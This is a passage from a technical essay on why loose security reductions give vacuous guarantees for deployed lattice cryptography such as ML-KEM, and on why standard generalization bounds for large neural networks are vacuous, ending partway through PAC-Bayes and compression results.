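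### The dimension that the proof would need

The guarantee becomes non-vacuous once the lattice is large enough, and Gärtner calculated how large. He first made the reduction more efficient, for example by reusing vectors from the intermediate rounds, which saves a factor of 2n³. He then designed an encryption scheme around the improved reduction and searched for the smallest n at which any attack below 128 bits would give a lattice algorithm faster than the best known one.

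For that comparison he used BKZ, the method that performs best in practice. BKZ shortens the vectors of a large lattice by solving nearly exact shortest-vector problems in blocks of a smaller dimension β. Larger blocks give shorter vectors, but solving each block takes about 2^(0.2563β) steps on a quantum computer.

The paper's introduction gives the answer as n ≈ 35,800, but its detailed list of parameters has 39,419. At that size, the solver would take about 2⁶¹⁴ steps to find vectors within a factor of 2⁵⁰ of the optimum. BKZ needs blocks of dimension 2,395 to do as well, which also takes 2⁶¹⁴ steps. Typical LWE schemes use a dimension of about 1,000 and are designed for 256 bits of security.

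Gärtner also tried a scheme that varies its noise level from key to key. An attack on it must work across a range of noise levels, so the solver no longer has to search for the right one. This removes a factor of 1/ε and lowers the dimension. The introduction gives the new dimension as about 29,900, while the detailed list gives 32,890.

A better reduction of the same kind still wouldn't cover the deployed sizes. Even if a 2¹²⁸ attack gave a 2¹²⁸ lattice solver, with no overhead from the reduction, the scheme would need n ≈ 9,400. The approximation factor is so large that the solver is guaranteed to find only fairly long vectors, which known algorithms already find quickly unless the dimension is very high. Gates (2018) had earlier derived parameters of ordinary size from Regev's reduction, but Gärtner points out that this was possible only because Gates treated the approximate problem as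 if it were as hard as an exact one.

Nobody has found lattices that are much harder than random ones at the relevant approximation factors, but if rare ones exist, they would strengthen the guarantee, because the theorem covers the worst case. To allow for them, Gärtner replaced the best practical algorithms with slower ones that provably work on every lattice. He also worked out parameters for a stronger kind of security, in which the attacker may submit its own ciphertexts and see how they decrypt. The standard conversion to this stronger security has a loose proof too, so the underlying scheme must be designed for 516 bits of security instead of 128.

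| Attacker, and lattice algorithms used for comparison | n, fixed noise | n, variable noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the public key and a ciphertext; best practical algorithms | 39,419 | 32,890 |
| Sees only the public key and a ciphertext; provably correct algorithms | 5,782 | 4,701 |
| Can also have ciphertexts decrypted; best practical algorithms | 104,056 | 79,510 |
| Can also have ciphertexts decrypted; provably correct algorithms | 17,093 | 12,767 |

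Even the smallest entry is more than four times the dimension in common use. Gärtner calls the schemes far too inefficient for most purposes, but unlike the deployed ones, they have a concrete guarantee that rests only on the hardness of a standard lattice problem. He stresses that this does not show that the deployed schemes are insecure.

### What ML-KEM rests on

ML-KEM's designers chose its parameters by estimating how much computation known attacks require. The two main attacks, primal and dual, rewrite the noisy equations as a lattice in which a short vector reveals the secret, and then run BKZ. The analyst calculates the block size BKZ needs and, to be cautious, counts the computation for only one sieve in a block of that size. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the designers used elaborate simulators to predict how such algorithms behave.

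The sieving costs are also partly heuristic. *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving* (2025) describes the usual assumption that after each round the vectors are spread evenly and independently through a thin shell. According to *Smooth Sailing through Spherical Shells* (2026), the post-quantum standards "vitally rely" on cost estimates of this kind. That paper proves that sieving takes time 2^(0.292n) on random lattices, the same rate the heuristic predicts. The proof gives firmer support to the cost estimate for this attack, but it can't rule out a faster attack.

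Regev's theorem could not have supplied the parameters even if it were tight. It requires noise with a width above 2√n, which is about 55 at dimension 768. The standard's ML-KEM-768 version draws its noise from the whole numbers from −2 to 2, which gives a width of about 2.5 on the same scale. ML-KEM also uses module-LWE, in which the equations have extra algebraic structure that shortens keys and speeds up arithmetic. Module-LWE has its own worst-case reductions, from problems on lattices with the same structure, but Gärtner notes that designers don't typically use those to argue for concrete security either. The specification of FrodoKEM, a scheme without this structure, includes a worst-case reduction, but only as a qualitative argument.

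On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its Claude models, that attacks that extra structure. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI und Kryptografie*, explains that it solves certain problems on structured lattices, including variants of module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time as the degree of the structure grows. Quasi-polynomial functions, such as n^(log n), outgrow every polynomial, but for large enough n they are far smaller than the exponential running time of sieving.

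ML-KEM is not broken, and a review group of 21 cryptographers agreed with Anthropic on this. Antipov (2026), in *Claude нашёл квантовый алгоритм против задач, на которых держатся стандарты ML-KEM*, reports that the quantum algorithm Claude found would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break the smallest keys. Trying every possible 256-bit message takes only 2²⁵⁶. An attack that is fast asymptotically can therefore be useless at the deployed size, as can a security proof.

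Researchers still cite the worst-case reductions. Majenz and Sisinni (2026), in *Provable decryption failure security for practical lattice-based PKE*, call LWE and its structured variants particularly attractive because the variants have reductions from worst-case lattice problems and because no known technique uses their structure to improve quantum attacks. The first reason is correct as a statement about asymptotic theorems, though cryptographers disagree about how much qualitative support such theorems give. The second no longer holds asymptotically because of Claude's algorithm, but it still holds at the sizes in use.

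### Attempts at better reductions

Theorists have improved several steps of the reduction since 2005. *Beyond LWE* mentions a quantum method by Sudo, Tezuka, Hara and Yoshida that recovers the LWE secret with only two calls to the distinguisher. If it replaced all nq calls of the number-by-number search, it would save about 30 of the 524 bits at n = 1,024 with Regev's modulus. Other work tries to use fewer equations, because a real scheme publishes only a limited number of them. *Sample-Preserving Search-to-Decision Reduction for Noisy Linear Equations over Large Moduli* (2026) concerns ways of finding the secret with no more equations than the distinguisher uses.

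Aggarwal and colleagues reduced the approximation factor γ instead. Regev's reduction runs in polynomial time, while theirs can take 2^(δn) steps, for any small positive constant δ, but lowers γ from about n^1.5 to about n. Their reduction also doesn't need a quantum computer. The best earlier factor without one was about n². They argue that polynomial time is the wrong standard here, since the best known algorithms for these problems take exponential time.

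By their rule of thumb, going from n^1.5 to n raises the work needed to solve the lattice problem at n = 1,024 from about 2⁷⁴ to about 2⁹⁹. That is still short of 2¹²⁸, even before any loss in the reduction. The extra running time of 2^(δn) weakens the guarantee further, since it is already 2⁵¹ at δ = 0.05. The theorem also leaves powers of log n unspecified, so it can't be used as it stands to set parameters.

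New worst-case reductions are still asymptotic. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for SIS over integers* (2026) covers the related problem of finding a small whole-number solution to random linear equations. It shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for random instances would approximate SIVP on every lattice to within a factor of about n^1.5, the same factor as in Regev's reduction.

### A bound proven at the deployed size

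Some guarantees about ML-KEM do hold at its real parameters. One limits the probability that two honest parties end up with different keys. ML-KEM allows a tiny probability of such a decryption failure because this makes it more efficient.

In ML-KEM-768, the sender encodes each of 256 message bits as 0 or 1,665, which is about half the modulus 3,329. The receiver recovers each number with some noise added and rounds to the nearer of the two values. This gives the wrong bit if the noise exceeds about 832 in either direction. Some of the noise comes from the LWE errors, and the rest comes from compression, in which the sender rounds the ciphertext to shorten it.

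The standard reports a failure probability of about 2⁻¹⁶⁴·⁸. The usual calculation behind that figure treats the rounding errors as if they came from independent, uniformly random numbers, although the errors depend on each other and on the same public matrix. Barbosa and colleagues proved a bound without this assumption, but it is weaker, at about 2⁻⁸⁰. Qayyum and Bezzateev obtained a bound of 2⁻¹²⁷ by assuming that one of the two rounding errors always takes its worst possible value.

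Duriez and Tommasini (2026), in *Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768*, tracked how the two rounding errors depend on each other. They bounded the failure probability for each bit, added the 256 bounds, and checked the total in exact fractions. The total failure probability is at most 2⁻¹⁶⁴·⁸¹, almost the same as the heuristic figure. If people used ML-KEM-768 for 2⁶⁴ key exchanges, the probability of at least one failure would be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Under the older guarantee of 2⁻⁸⁰, that probability could be as high as one in 65,000.

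A proof can apply at the deployed size here because the quantity is a probability in a completely specified experiment. The theorem doesn't have to cover every program an attacker might write, and it doesn't assume that any problem is hard. Duriez and Tommasini do idealize the scheme a little by treating the public matrix and the noise as truly random, whereas ML-KEM computes both from short seeds with a hash function.

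They also assume that the message is fixed before anyone sees the public key. An attacker could instead study the key and look for encryptions likely to fail. This is serious because, as Majenz and Sisinni report, a single failure can be enough to recover the secret key. To address this threat, they return to a reduction, proving for a simplified version of the encryption scheme inside ML-KEM that anyone who can use the public key to find failures more easily could also solve module-LWE.

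## Whether a loose reduction is still evidence of security

Regev's theorem gives no useful security bound at the sizes of deployed lattice schemes, but many cryptographers still count it as evidence that these schemes are secure. Micciancio and Regev, whom Gärtner quotes, wrote that a reduction of this kind shows "there are no fundamental flaws in the design" of an encryption scheme. They thought that choosing parameters from the reduction was overly conservative and that designers could choose them by other means.

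### What the noise condition predicted

The best argument for this view is that a condition in Regev's proof marked a real boundary before anyone knew of an attack beyond it. The proof needs noise with a width above 2√n, which in 2005 could have been only a convenience for the proof. Six years later, Arora and Ge found a faster algorithm for LWE with narrower noise. If the width is nᵗ for some constant t below 1/2, and the modulus is large enough, their algorithm takes about 2 to the power n²ᵗ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With t = 1/4, the exponent grows like √n instead of n.

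Designers crossed that boundary anyway. ML-KEM-768 uses much narrower noise than the theorem requires, and each error is one of only five values. An attacker can subtract each of these values separately from the difference between the two sides of a noisy equation, then multiply the five results. One of the results must be zero, so the product is zero, which gives a noise-free equation of degree five. The attacker then treats every product of up to five secret numbers as a separate unknown, which makes about 2⁴¹ unknowns for 768 secret numbers. Solving for them takes roughly as many equations, and a public key supplies only 768. The asymptotic boundary therefore doesn't determine whether this attack works at the deployed size.

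A worst-case reduction also helps only if the worst case is hard. Chatterjee and colleagues repeat an example from Daniel Bernstein about discrete logarithms in finite fields. In a field with 2ᵏ elements, anyone can disguise a given instance as a random one, so random instances are as hard as the hardest. That equivalence is tight, but researchers have since completely broken the problem. Fields with a prime number of elements have no such equivalence, and some primes give much easier problems than others. Yet the problem has resisted attack for well-chosen primes of more than 1,024 bits.

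The structured lattices behind ML-KEM now raise a similar worry. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 solves some variants of module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. If a worst-case reduction covers one of those variants, the algorithm also solves the corresponding lattice problem in the worst case. The reduction is still correct, but the lattice problem is asymptotically far easier for a quantum computer than people believed.

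For plain LWE, a loose reduction is still some qualitative evidence of security. A design whose keys are all easy instances, such as the knapsack scheme, tends to fail at every size, and Regev's theorem makes that kind of failure unlikely. But the theorem doesn't rule out an attack that removes 40 or 60 bits of security at dimension 1,024.

### A floor under the security

Peikert makes a stronger claim, that worst-case reductions give "a true lower bound on security" and prevent the unexpected attacks that have broken schemes without them. However much attacks on a scheme improve, breaking it can never be easier than solving the lattice problem by more than the reduction's loss. If that bound were high enough, users wouldn't have to worry about unknown attacks.

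At deployed sizes, the proven lower bound on the work an attack needs is less than a single step. Chatterjee and colleagues say Peikert's description would be fair if the reductions were tight and the approximation factor small, but neither is true. They call such language misleading for readers who want practical assurances. In 2016 they still hoped that larger lattices could make the guarantee meaningful with tolerable overhead, and advised considering them for data that must stay secret for decades. The lattices in Gärtner's later calculation have more than thirty times the usual dimension, which makes this approach hard to recommend.

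The argument matters most when people choose between schemes. NTRU is a lattice encryption scheme from 1996 that several standards bodies have adopted. In its original form it has no worst-case reduction, and Chatterjee and colleagues report that theorists routinely disparage it for this. They think the supposed advantage of the newer schemes has "a flimsy scientific foundation". Gärtner agrees that the reductions are not a strong argument for choosing LWE schemes over NTRU. He also suggests that researchers may have put less effort into looking for other kinds of attack on LWE because the theorem guarantees, asymptotically, that none can do much better than lattice algorithms.

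### How people use loose proofs

Koblitz and Menezes object to the term "provable security", which outsiders take to mean certainty, and to the habit of reporting a tightness gap and then ignoring it. They don't oppose proofs in cryptography. In a 2016 paper with Chatterjee and Sarkar, they said they knew of no standardized or deployed protocol whose parameters properly made up for the tightness gap in its proof.

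Complexity leveraging produces some of the largest gaps. Certain signature proofs cover only a forger who names the target message before seeing the public key, but real forgers can choose it later. To extend the proof to real forgers, the solver guesses the 256-bit hash of the message the forger will pick, and is right once in 2²⁵⁶ attempts. For a scheme based on factoring, a 128-bit guarantee would then require a factoring problem that takes 2³⁸⁴ steps, or a modulus of about 40,000 bits. Boneh and Boyen applied the technique to identity-based encryption, where any string, such as an e-mail address, can serve as a public key. They described the proof as "somewhat inefficient" and noted that larger parameters would make up for it. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that nobody would seriously recommend parameters of that size.

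Even experts who care about tightness don't always recommend larger parameters when a reduction is loose. Boyen compared three identity-based schemes in 2008 and preferred one partly for its "fairly efficient security reduction". Menezes noted in his 2012 talk *Another Look at Provable Security* that this scheme's loss is at least proportional to the number of hash queries, and that the losses of the other two grow with the square and the cube of that number. An internet standard that Boyen co-wrote includes two of these schemes and doesn't recommend larger parameters for either.

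A moderate gap also uses up the safety margin. Nobody is likely to spend even 2⁹⁶ steps on an attack soon. Designers still ask for 128 bits because attacks on the underlying problem tend to improve by a few bits at a time. A gap of 2³² reduces the proven security to 96 bits before any attack has improved.

Katz, defending the practice, called the demand that cryptographic proofs meet the standards of pure mathematics "snobbery at its purest". An anonymous reviewer of a paper by Koblitz and Menezes wrote that loose proofs are still "powerful qualitative indicators of security". The critics grant that proofs force authors to define a scheme precisely, and that an obstacle in a proof can point to a weakness in the design. Neither benefit depends on a tight bound. They also credit proofs with ruling out whole classes of attack, which lets testers look elsewhere, but this benefit does depend on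 the bound's numerical value.

The sharpest dispute concerned HMAC, a widely used message authentication code built from a hash function. The hash function processes a message block by block, using a compression function to combine the current state and the next block into a new state. An early proof for HMAC assumed that collisions in the hash function were hard to find, and attacks on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 undermined it. *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (Bellare, 2006) assumed only that the compression function is pseudorandom, meaning that without the key nobody can tell its outputs from random ones. Bellare argued that this restored a guarantee and helped explain why HMAC had resisted attack even with the weakened hash functions.

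Bellare also estimated how long NMAC, a close relative of HMAC that is easier to analyze, stays secure. For messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, his estimate was 2⁴⁴ messages with MD5 and 2⁶⁰ with SHA-1. Koblitz and Menezes noticed that the reduction used a pair of messages that exists but that nobody knows how to find. The theorem therefore had to assume that the compression function resists attackers with similar hard-to-find information built in. One such attacker knows the block for which a certain output bit is most often 1 across all keys. With c-bit keys, asking for the output on that block gives an advantage of about 2^(−c/2) in one step, while an attacker who guesses keys needs 2^(c/2) steps to do as well. Taking these attackers into account lowers the guarantee to 2²² messages for MD5 and 2³⁰ for SHA-1.

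Koblitz and Menezes called this a fundamental flaw. Lindell replied that there was "NO FLAW here whatsoever" (quoted in Bernstein (2012), *The HMAC brawl*). Lindell was right about the theorem, but the estimate a practitioner would have relied on was wrong. Gaži, Pietrzak and Rybár (2014), in *The Exact PRF-Security of NMAC and HMAC*, add that few cryptographers knew about such attackers in 2006 and that many papers made the same mistake. The paper also disproves a bound for HMAC published by Koblitz and Menezes, who then revised their claim. In *Response to Crypto 2014 Paper by Gaži, Pietrzak, and Rybár* (2014), Koblitz and Menezes complained that their earlier paper already contained a result very similar to the new one by Gaži, Pietrzak and Rybár.

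### Attacks inside the gap

A loose reduction leaves room for attacks that are easier than solving the hard problem, and researchers have found some. So a loose reduction doesn't support Shoup's claim that a security proof leaves an attacker only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem".

The clearest case is the attack on message authentication with many users, in which the attacker checks each trial key against everyone's tags at once. Menezes works it out for CMAC, an authentication code based on a block cipher, with 80-bit keys and about a million (2²⁰) users. The attacker can expect to find one user's key in 2⁶⁰ steps instead of 2⁸⁰, a gain of exactly the 20 bits that the proof loses. Similarly, Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at HMAC*, report a practical multi-user attack on the version of HMAC in a US government standard, although that version is provably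 secure for a single user.

Hybrid encryption has the same weakness. To send a long message, software usually encrypts a fresh session key with a public-key scheme, then encrypts the message under that key with a faster cipher. Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali proved in *Public-Key Encryption in a Multi-user Setting* that public-key encryption secure for one user is also secure for many. But the general reduction loses a factor equal to the number of users times the number of messages each receives. For a billion users who receive a million messages each, the loss is about 50 bits.

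Zaverucha found multi-user attacks on some standardized hybrid schemes in *Hybrid Encryption in the Multi-User Setting* (2012). Giacon, Kiltz and Poettering showed in *Hybrid Encryption in a Multi-User Setting, Revisited* (2017) that every hybrid scheme with a deterministic message cipher is vulnerable to such attacks. With N sessions and K possible session keys, their attacks succeed with probability of about N²/K. For 128-bit keys and 2⁴⁰ sessions, this is 2⁻⁴⁸, compared with 2⁻⁸⁸ for 2⁴⁰ guesses at the key of a single session. The ratio between these probabilities is N, which is also the loss factor in the general reduction from many sessions to one. Giacon and colleagues caution that the attacks don't strictly prove that every such reduction must be loose, because they depend on the key length, which doesn't appear in the bound.

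HMAC is a less clear case. Gaži and colleagues proved that if an attacker can tell the compression function from random with advantage ε, then the advantage against NMAC is at most about ℓqε, for q messages of ℓ blocks each. To show that this loss can occur, they built a compression function with a small fraction of weak keys. Under a weak key, the function always returns the same value, which is itself a weak key, so a computation that reaches a weak key gets stuck. The attacker submits pairs of messages that differ only in their last block. If the computation gets stuck before that block, both messages receive the same tag. Each pair has about ℓ chances to get stuck, so the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to ℓqε.

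Chatterjee and colleagues count this as the "nightmare scenario", Menezes's name for a gap that contains a real attack. That goes too far for HMAC in practice, because Gaži and colleagues designed their compression function to fail and nobody has shown that SHA-256 has such weak keys. Their result still means that a better guarantee requires assuming more about the compression function than pseudorandomness.

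### Gaps that came from the proof

Other gaps have shrunk or vanished without any change to the scheme. Coron, and later Kakvi and Kiltz, tightened the reduction for full-domain-hash signatures. For Schnorr signatures, Kiltz, Masny and Pan gave a tight reduction from single-user to multi-user security without putting the public key in the hash, although they needed stronger assumptions than the flawed proof did.

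The security proof for Boneh and Franklin's identity-based encryption scheme has been revised several times. An authority issues each user's decryption key, and the attacker may request the keys of other users and the decryption of other messages. Boneh and Franklin's original proof was wrong. Galindo corrected it, Zhang and Imai found a more direct proof, and Chatterjee and colleagues improved the solver's record-keeping. The table shows the losses for an attacker who makes 2⁶⁴ hash queries, 2³⁰ decryption requests and 2²⁰ key requests.

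| Argument for the same scheme | Loss grows with | Loss in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Galindo's corrected proof | (hash queries)³ | 2¹⁹² |
| Zhang and Imai's proof | decryptions × keys × hash queries | 2¹¹⁴ |
| The same proof with better record-keeping | keys × hash queries | 2⁸⁴ |
| Proof under a stronger assumption | keys | 2²⁰ |
| Informal argument that key requests don't help | nothing | about 1 |

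The last row depends on attackers being able to make realistic pairs of public and decryption keys for themselves. The authority has a secret number s and publishes two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q = sP. A user's identity hashes to a point, and the decryption key is s times that point. An attacker can pick any number k and compute kP and kQ, and kQ is also s times kP. It is hard to see what a real pair would add, though this isn't a formal proof, because kP isn't the hash of any real user's identity. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore consider this gap harmless, and Koblitz and Menezes have argued the same about full-domain-hash signatures.

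A gap can also grow without any change to the scheme. The published tight proof for XMSS-T, a hash-based signature scheme, assumed that no output of a certain function had exactly one input leading to it. Peikert pointed out that for a random function, about 37 percent of the possible outputs have exactly one. Repairing the proof could add as much as 2⁶⁰ to the loss. The security theorem for SPHINCS+, a signature scheme that uses XMSS-T, already contained the same error, and later work addressed it there.

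The size of a gap is therefore a poor measure of danger. In the repair that Menezes suggests for message authentication, for example, each pair of users adds a public string, unique to their session, to every message before computing the tag. An attacker can then no longer compare one trial computation with everyone's tags, so the multi-user attack fails. The natural proof for the repaired code still loses a factor equal to the number of users, as it does for the original code, but only the original has a known attack that matches this loss.

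Tight reductions can mislead too. Suppose an attacker wants any one private key out of many. If all users share one elliptic curve, a tight reduction shows that this is as hard as finding a particular user's key, because someone looking for that key can give the attacker altered versions of that user's public key in place of everyone else's. If each user has a different curve, this method doesn't work and nobody knows a tight reduction. Koblitz and Menezes think it defies common sense to conclude that sharing a curve is safer.

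### What an impossibility theorem rules out

For some schemes, theorists have proved that no tight reduction of a certain kind exists. Coron's 2002 argument about full-domain-hash signatures starts by assuming a tight reduction exists. One could run it until it signs a message, rewind it to just before the signature request, and submit that signature as a forgery. Under a genuine RSA key each message has only one valid signature, so the submitted signature is identical to one a forger would produce. The reduction then inverts RSA without a forger, which contradicts the assumption that RSA is hard to invert. A reduction avoids this only if it usually can't sign the messages whose forgeries would help it, and that loosens the reduction by a factor of about the number of signatures.

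The forger in this argument is imaginary, so the theorem doesn't show whether real forgers exist. It also doesn't cover reductions that use fake keys, like the one by Kakvi and Kiltz.

Morgan, Pass and Shi, in *On the Adaptive Security of MACs and PRFs*, prove a broader result for message authentication codes and pseudorandom functions. Their attacker faces many users and may take over some of them along the way, learning their keys, before attacking another. The obvious reduction loses a factor equal to the number of users. They show that no reduction from standard assumptions can be tight if it is black-box, meaning that it runs the attack without examining the attack's code.

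Such theorems are a serious objection to dismissing a gap on the grounds that someone will surely find a better proof. They are still weaker evidence of danger than the example of Gaži and colleagues, in which a scheme meets the assumption and loses the security anyway.

### What practitioners can do

The direct remedy is to enlarge the parameters. Users of HMAC sometimes do this by accident, because they need SHA-256 for other purposes. Chatterjee and colleagues put the total loss at 80 bits for 2²⁵ users and 2³⁰ messages of up to 2²⁵ blocks. This leaves 48 bits of security with MD5, 80 with SHA-1 and 176 with SHA-256. The SHA-256 figure assumes 256-bit keys and tags, but a US government standard recommends 128-bit keys for 128 bits of security and allows 64-bit tags. The figure also assumes that the compression function is pseudorandom, which its designers weren't aiming for. In 2016 Chatterjee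 and colleagues knew of no paper that had tested this property.

Researchers can look for a tighter proof without users having to change anything, and they found one for TLS 1.3. For lattice-based protocols, tight proofs have required new designs. *Lattice-based Authenticated Key Exchange with Tight Security* (Pan, Wagner and Zeng, 2023) presents the first lattice-based authenticated key exchange protocol with a tight proof. Earlier protocols with tight proofs all relied on assumptions similar to Diffie-Hellman.

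Small changes to a scheme can remove an attack, as the session string does for message authentication. Gaži, Pietrzak and Tessaro look for such a change to HMAC. Giacon and colleagues consider three options for hybrid encryption. The first is to use longer session keys, which requires a different public-key component because stretching the existing short key doesn't prevent collisions. The second is to randomize the message cipher, which uses up randomness and lengthens the ciphertext. The third, which they prefer, is to feed the public-key part of the ciphertext into the message cipher as a tag, so that two sessions with the same key still encrypt differently. With their constructions, the attacker's chance of success grows with N/K instead of N²/K.

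Most deployed schemes rely on years of failed attacks, and Koblitz and Menezes consider this "old-fashioned cryptanalysis" essential whatever the proofs show. But the attacks must target the scheme itself. The designers of MQDSS, a signature scheme based on systems of quadratic equations, offered an asymptotic reduction only as evidence for their general approach. They based its parameters on the fastest known attacks on the equations, aiming for 128 bits of security. In August 2019, while MQDSS was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard, Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2⁹⁵ operations. Their attack takes exponential time, so it doesn't contradict the reduction, and larger parameters would make it infeasible.

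## Why standard generalization bounds are vacuous for large networks

A generalization bound becomes vacuous when training can choose among too many models for the amount of data, much as a security reduction does when the solver is far less efficient than the attack. The simplest generalization bound takes two steps to derive and already shows how large the problem is.

### A bound in two steps

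Suppose someone fixes a model before seeing any data and then runs it on m independent examples. The loss on each example lies in a range of width Δ, which is 1 for an error rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent measurements can stray from its true mean. The probability that the expected loss exceeds the measured average by more than t is at most

exp(−2mt² / Δ²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

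Δ × √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

With ten million examples and a confidence level of 95 percent, that is 0.0004 × Δ. The size of the model doesn't matter.

This argument fails for a trained model because the choice of model depends on the examples. Suppose a million models each answer 20 yes-or-no questions by coin toss. Each has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right, so at least one probably does. If we choose that model for its perfect score, it will still get about half of all new questions wrong.

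The second step accounts for this choice. It uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. Before seeing the data, we give every model h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. We apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with failure probability δ × P(h). These failure probabilities sum to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for all models at once, including the one that training picks.

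A code supplies the weights. If we describe each model by a string of bits, and no description is the beginning of another, then the numbers 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. A model with compressed size C therefore gets weight 2^(−C), and the gap is at most

Δ × √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

Any code will do, provided someone fixed it before seeing the data.

For a language model with a billion 16-bit parameters and no compression, C is 16 billion. If the model is trained on ten million documents, the formula limits the gap to 23.5 × Δ. We have to count documents because the words within one are not independent. The gap can never exceed Δ, so the guarantee is vacuous. The confidence level has almost no effect, since ln(1/δ) adds 3 to a numerator of 11 billion. The example is not extreme, since Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who start from the same formula in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably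 Generalize Better with Scale*, note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

To guarantee a gap of 0.1 × Δ, the bound requires the model's description length C to be at most about 289,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. The uncompressed model takes up two gigabytes, about 55,000 times as much, and would need about 550 billion training documents for the same guarantee. Even a gap just below Δ requires a description of at most 3.6 megabytes, or 2.9 bits per training document. The maximum description length is proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 × Δ allows only 0.029 bits per document.

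A bound that depends only on the type of network and its training error will be vacuous for large networks, however clever the proof. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks still reached a training error of almost zero. If there are ten classes of image, a network trained on random labels is wrong on about 90 percent of new images, so a valid bound must allow a gap of about 0.9 between its training and test error. The bound must allow the same gap for a network of the same type that reached the same training error on real labels.

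### VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and norms

The older theory measures the variety of models differently but has the same problem. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of models is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three points in a plane in all eight ways if the points aren't in a row, but they can't separate any set of four points in every possible way, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. The gap is roughly at most the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to m.

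According to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017), the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of parameters. A bound based on VC dimension is therefore usually vacuous unless there are at least as many training examples as parameters. The paper's experiments used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. A first layer of 72 units connected to every pixel has 56,448 weights, which is already more than the number of images. For the networks trained in the paper, the best known upper limits on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

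Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best model in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the actual inputs, averaged over many sets of labels. A class that can fit any random labels has the maximum complexity, which makes the bound vacuous.

Theorists therefore narrow the class to networks whose weights are small by some measure, called a norm. One of the best regarded is the path norm. To compute it, one multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input to the output, then adds up the products. For a two-layer network on MNIST, the theorem Dziugaite and Roy tested is vacuous once the path norm exceeds about 11 times the margin. The margin is how far the network's outputs lie on the correct side of the decision threshold.

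In one experiment, the path norm grew large enough to push the bound on the error rate above 1 within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the network did appreciably better than chance on its training examples. A strong penalty on the path norm kept the bound below 1, but still above the 50 percent error rate of guessing between the task's two classes. The penalty also left the network with a training error of 20 to 30 percent.

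More data can make norm-based bounds worse. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on growing portions of MNIST. The bounds they examined divide by √m, where m is the number of training examples, but they also multiply by quantities such as the distance the weights have moved from their starting values and the most that each layer can stretch its input. These quantities grew with m. Ten times as many examples reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds almost fivefold. These results came from updating the weights after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

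*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) still lists VC and norm-based bounds as vacuous for deep networks, and notes that some norm-based bounds contain constants that nobody can compute. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) notes that many PAC-Bayes bounds, a newer type, are also vacuous when applied to the weights of modern networks. However, the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples were PAC-Bayes bounds.

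### The PAC-Bayes inequality

The union bound charges for the exact description of one model. This is wasteful if many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. A PAC-Bayes bound instead covers a random model, drawn from a distribution Q that may depend on the data, and compares Q with a prior distribution P fixed beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ × √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

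Both averages are over models drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same models. If Q always gives the same model h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), and the formula is almost the same as the one from the union bound.

Spreading Q out lowers the KL penalty in the bound. If the prior is uniform over some interval for a weight, confining the weight to a particular thousandth of that interval adds about 10 bits to the penalty, while confining it to one half adds only 1 bit. However, the guarantee then applies to a network with random noise in its weights, which is not the one most people would deploy.

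Langford and Caruana used this idea around 2001 for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended it to networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of parameters. They trained a network in the usual way to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then adjusted its weights and the amount of noise in each one to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights.

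For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits, which is roughly one bit for every 63 parameters. The noisy network got about 3 percent of its training examples wrong, and the bound limited its expected error to 16.1 percent. Writing out every parameter with 16 bits would have given a limit of almost 700 percent. The square-root formula above gives about 24 percent here, but Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version that helps most when the training error is close to zero.

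Across six networks, the bounds on error ranged from 16 to 22 percent, while the noisy networks' error on test images was about 3 percent. The network with the highest bound had five times as many parameters as the one with the lowest. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the complexity term alone came to 1.35, more than the maximum possible error of 1. A vacuous bound is appropriate in that case, because the network did no better than a coin toss on new images.

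### Compressing image networks

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) moved to a much harder task, ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They took a small network designed for mobile phones, removed two thirds of its parameters and rounded the rest to a short list of values. The compressed network took up 452 kibibytes (KiB, units of 1,024 bytes). Allowing for the network's tolerance of noise reduced the effective size to 350 KiB.

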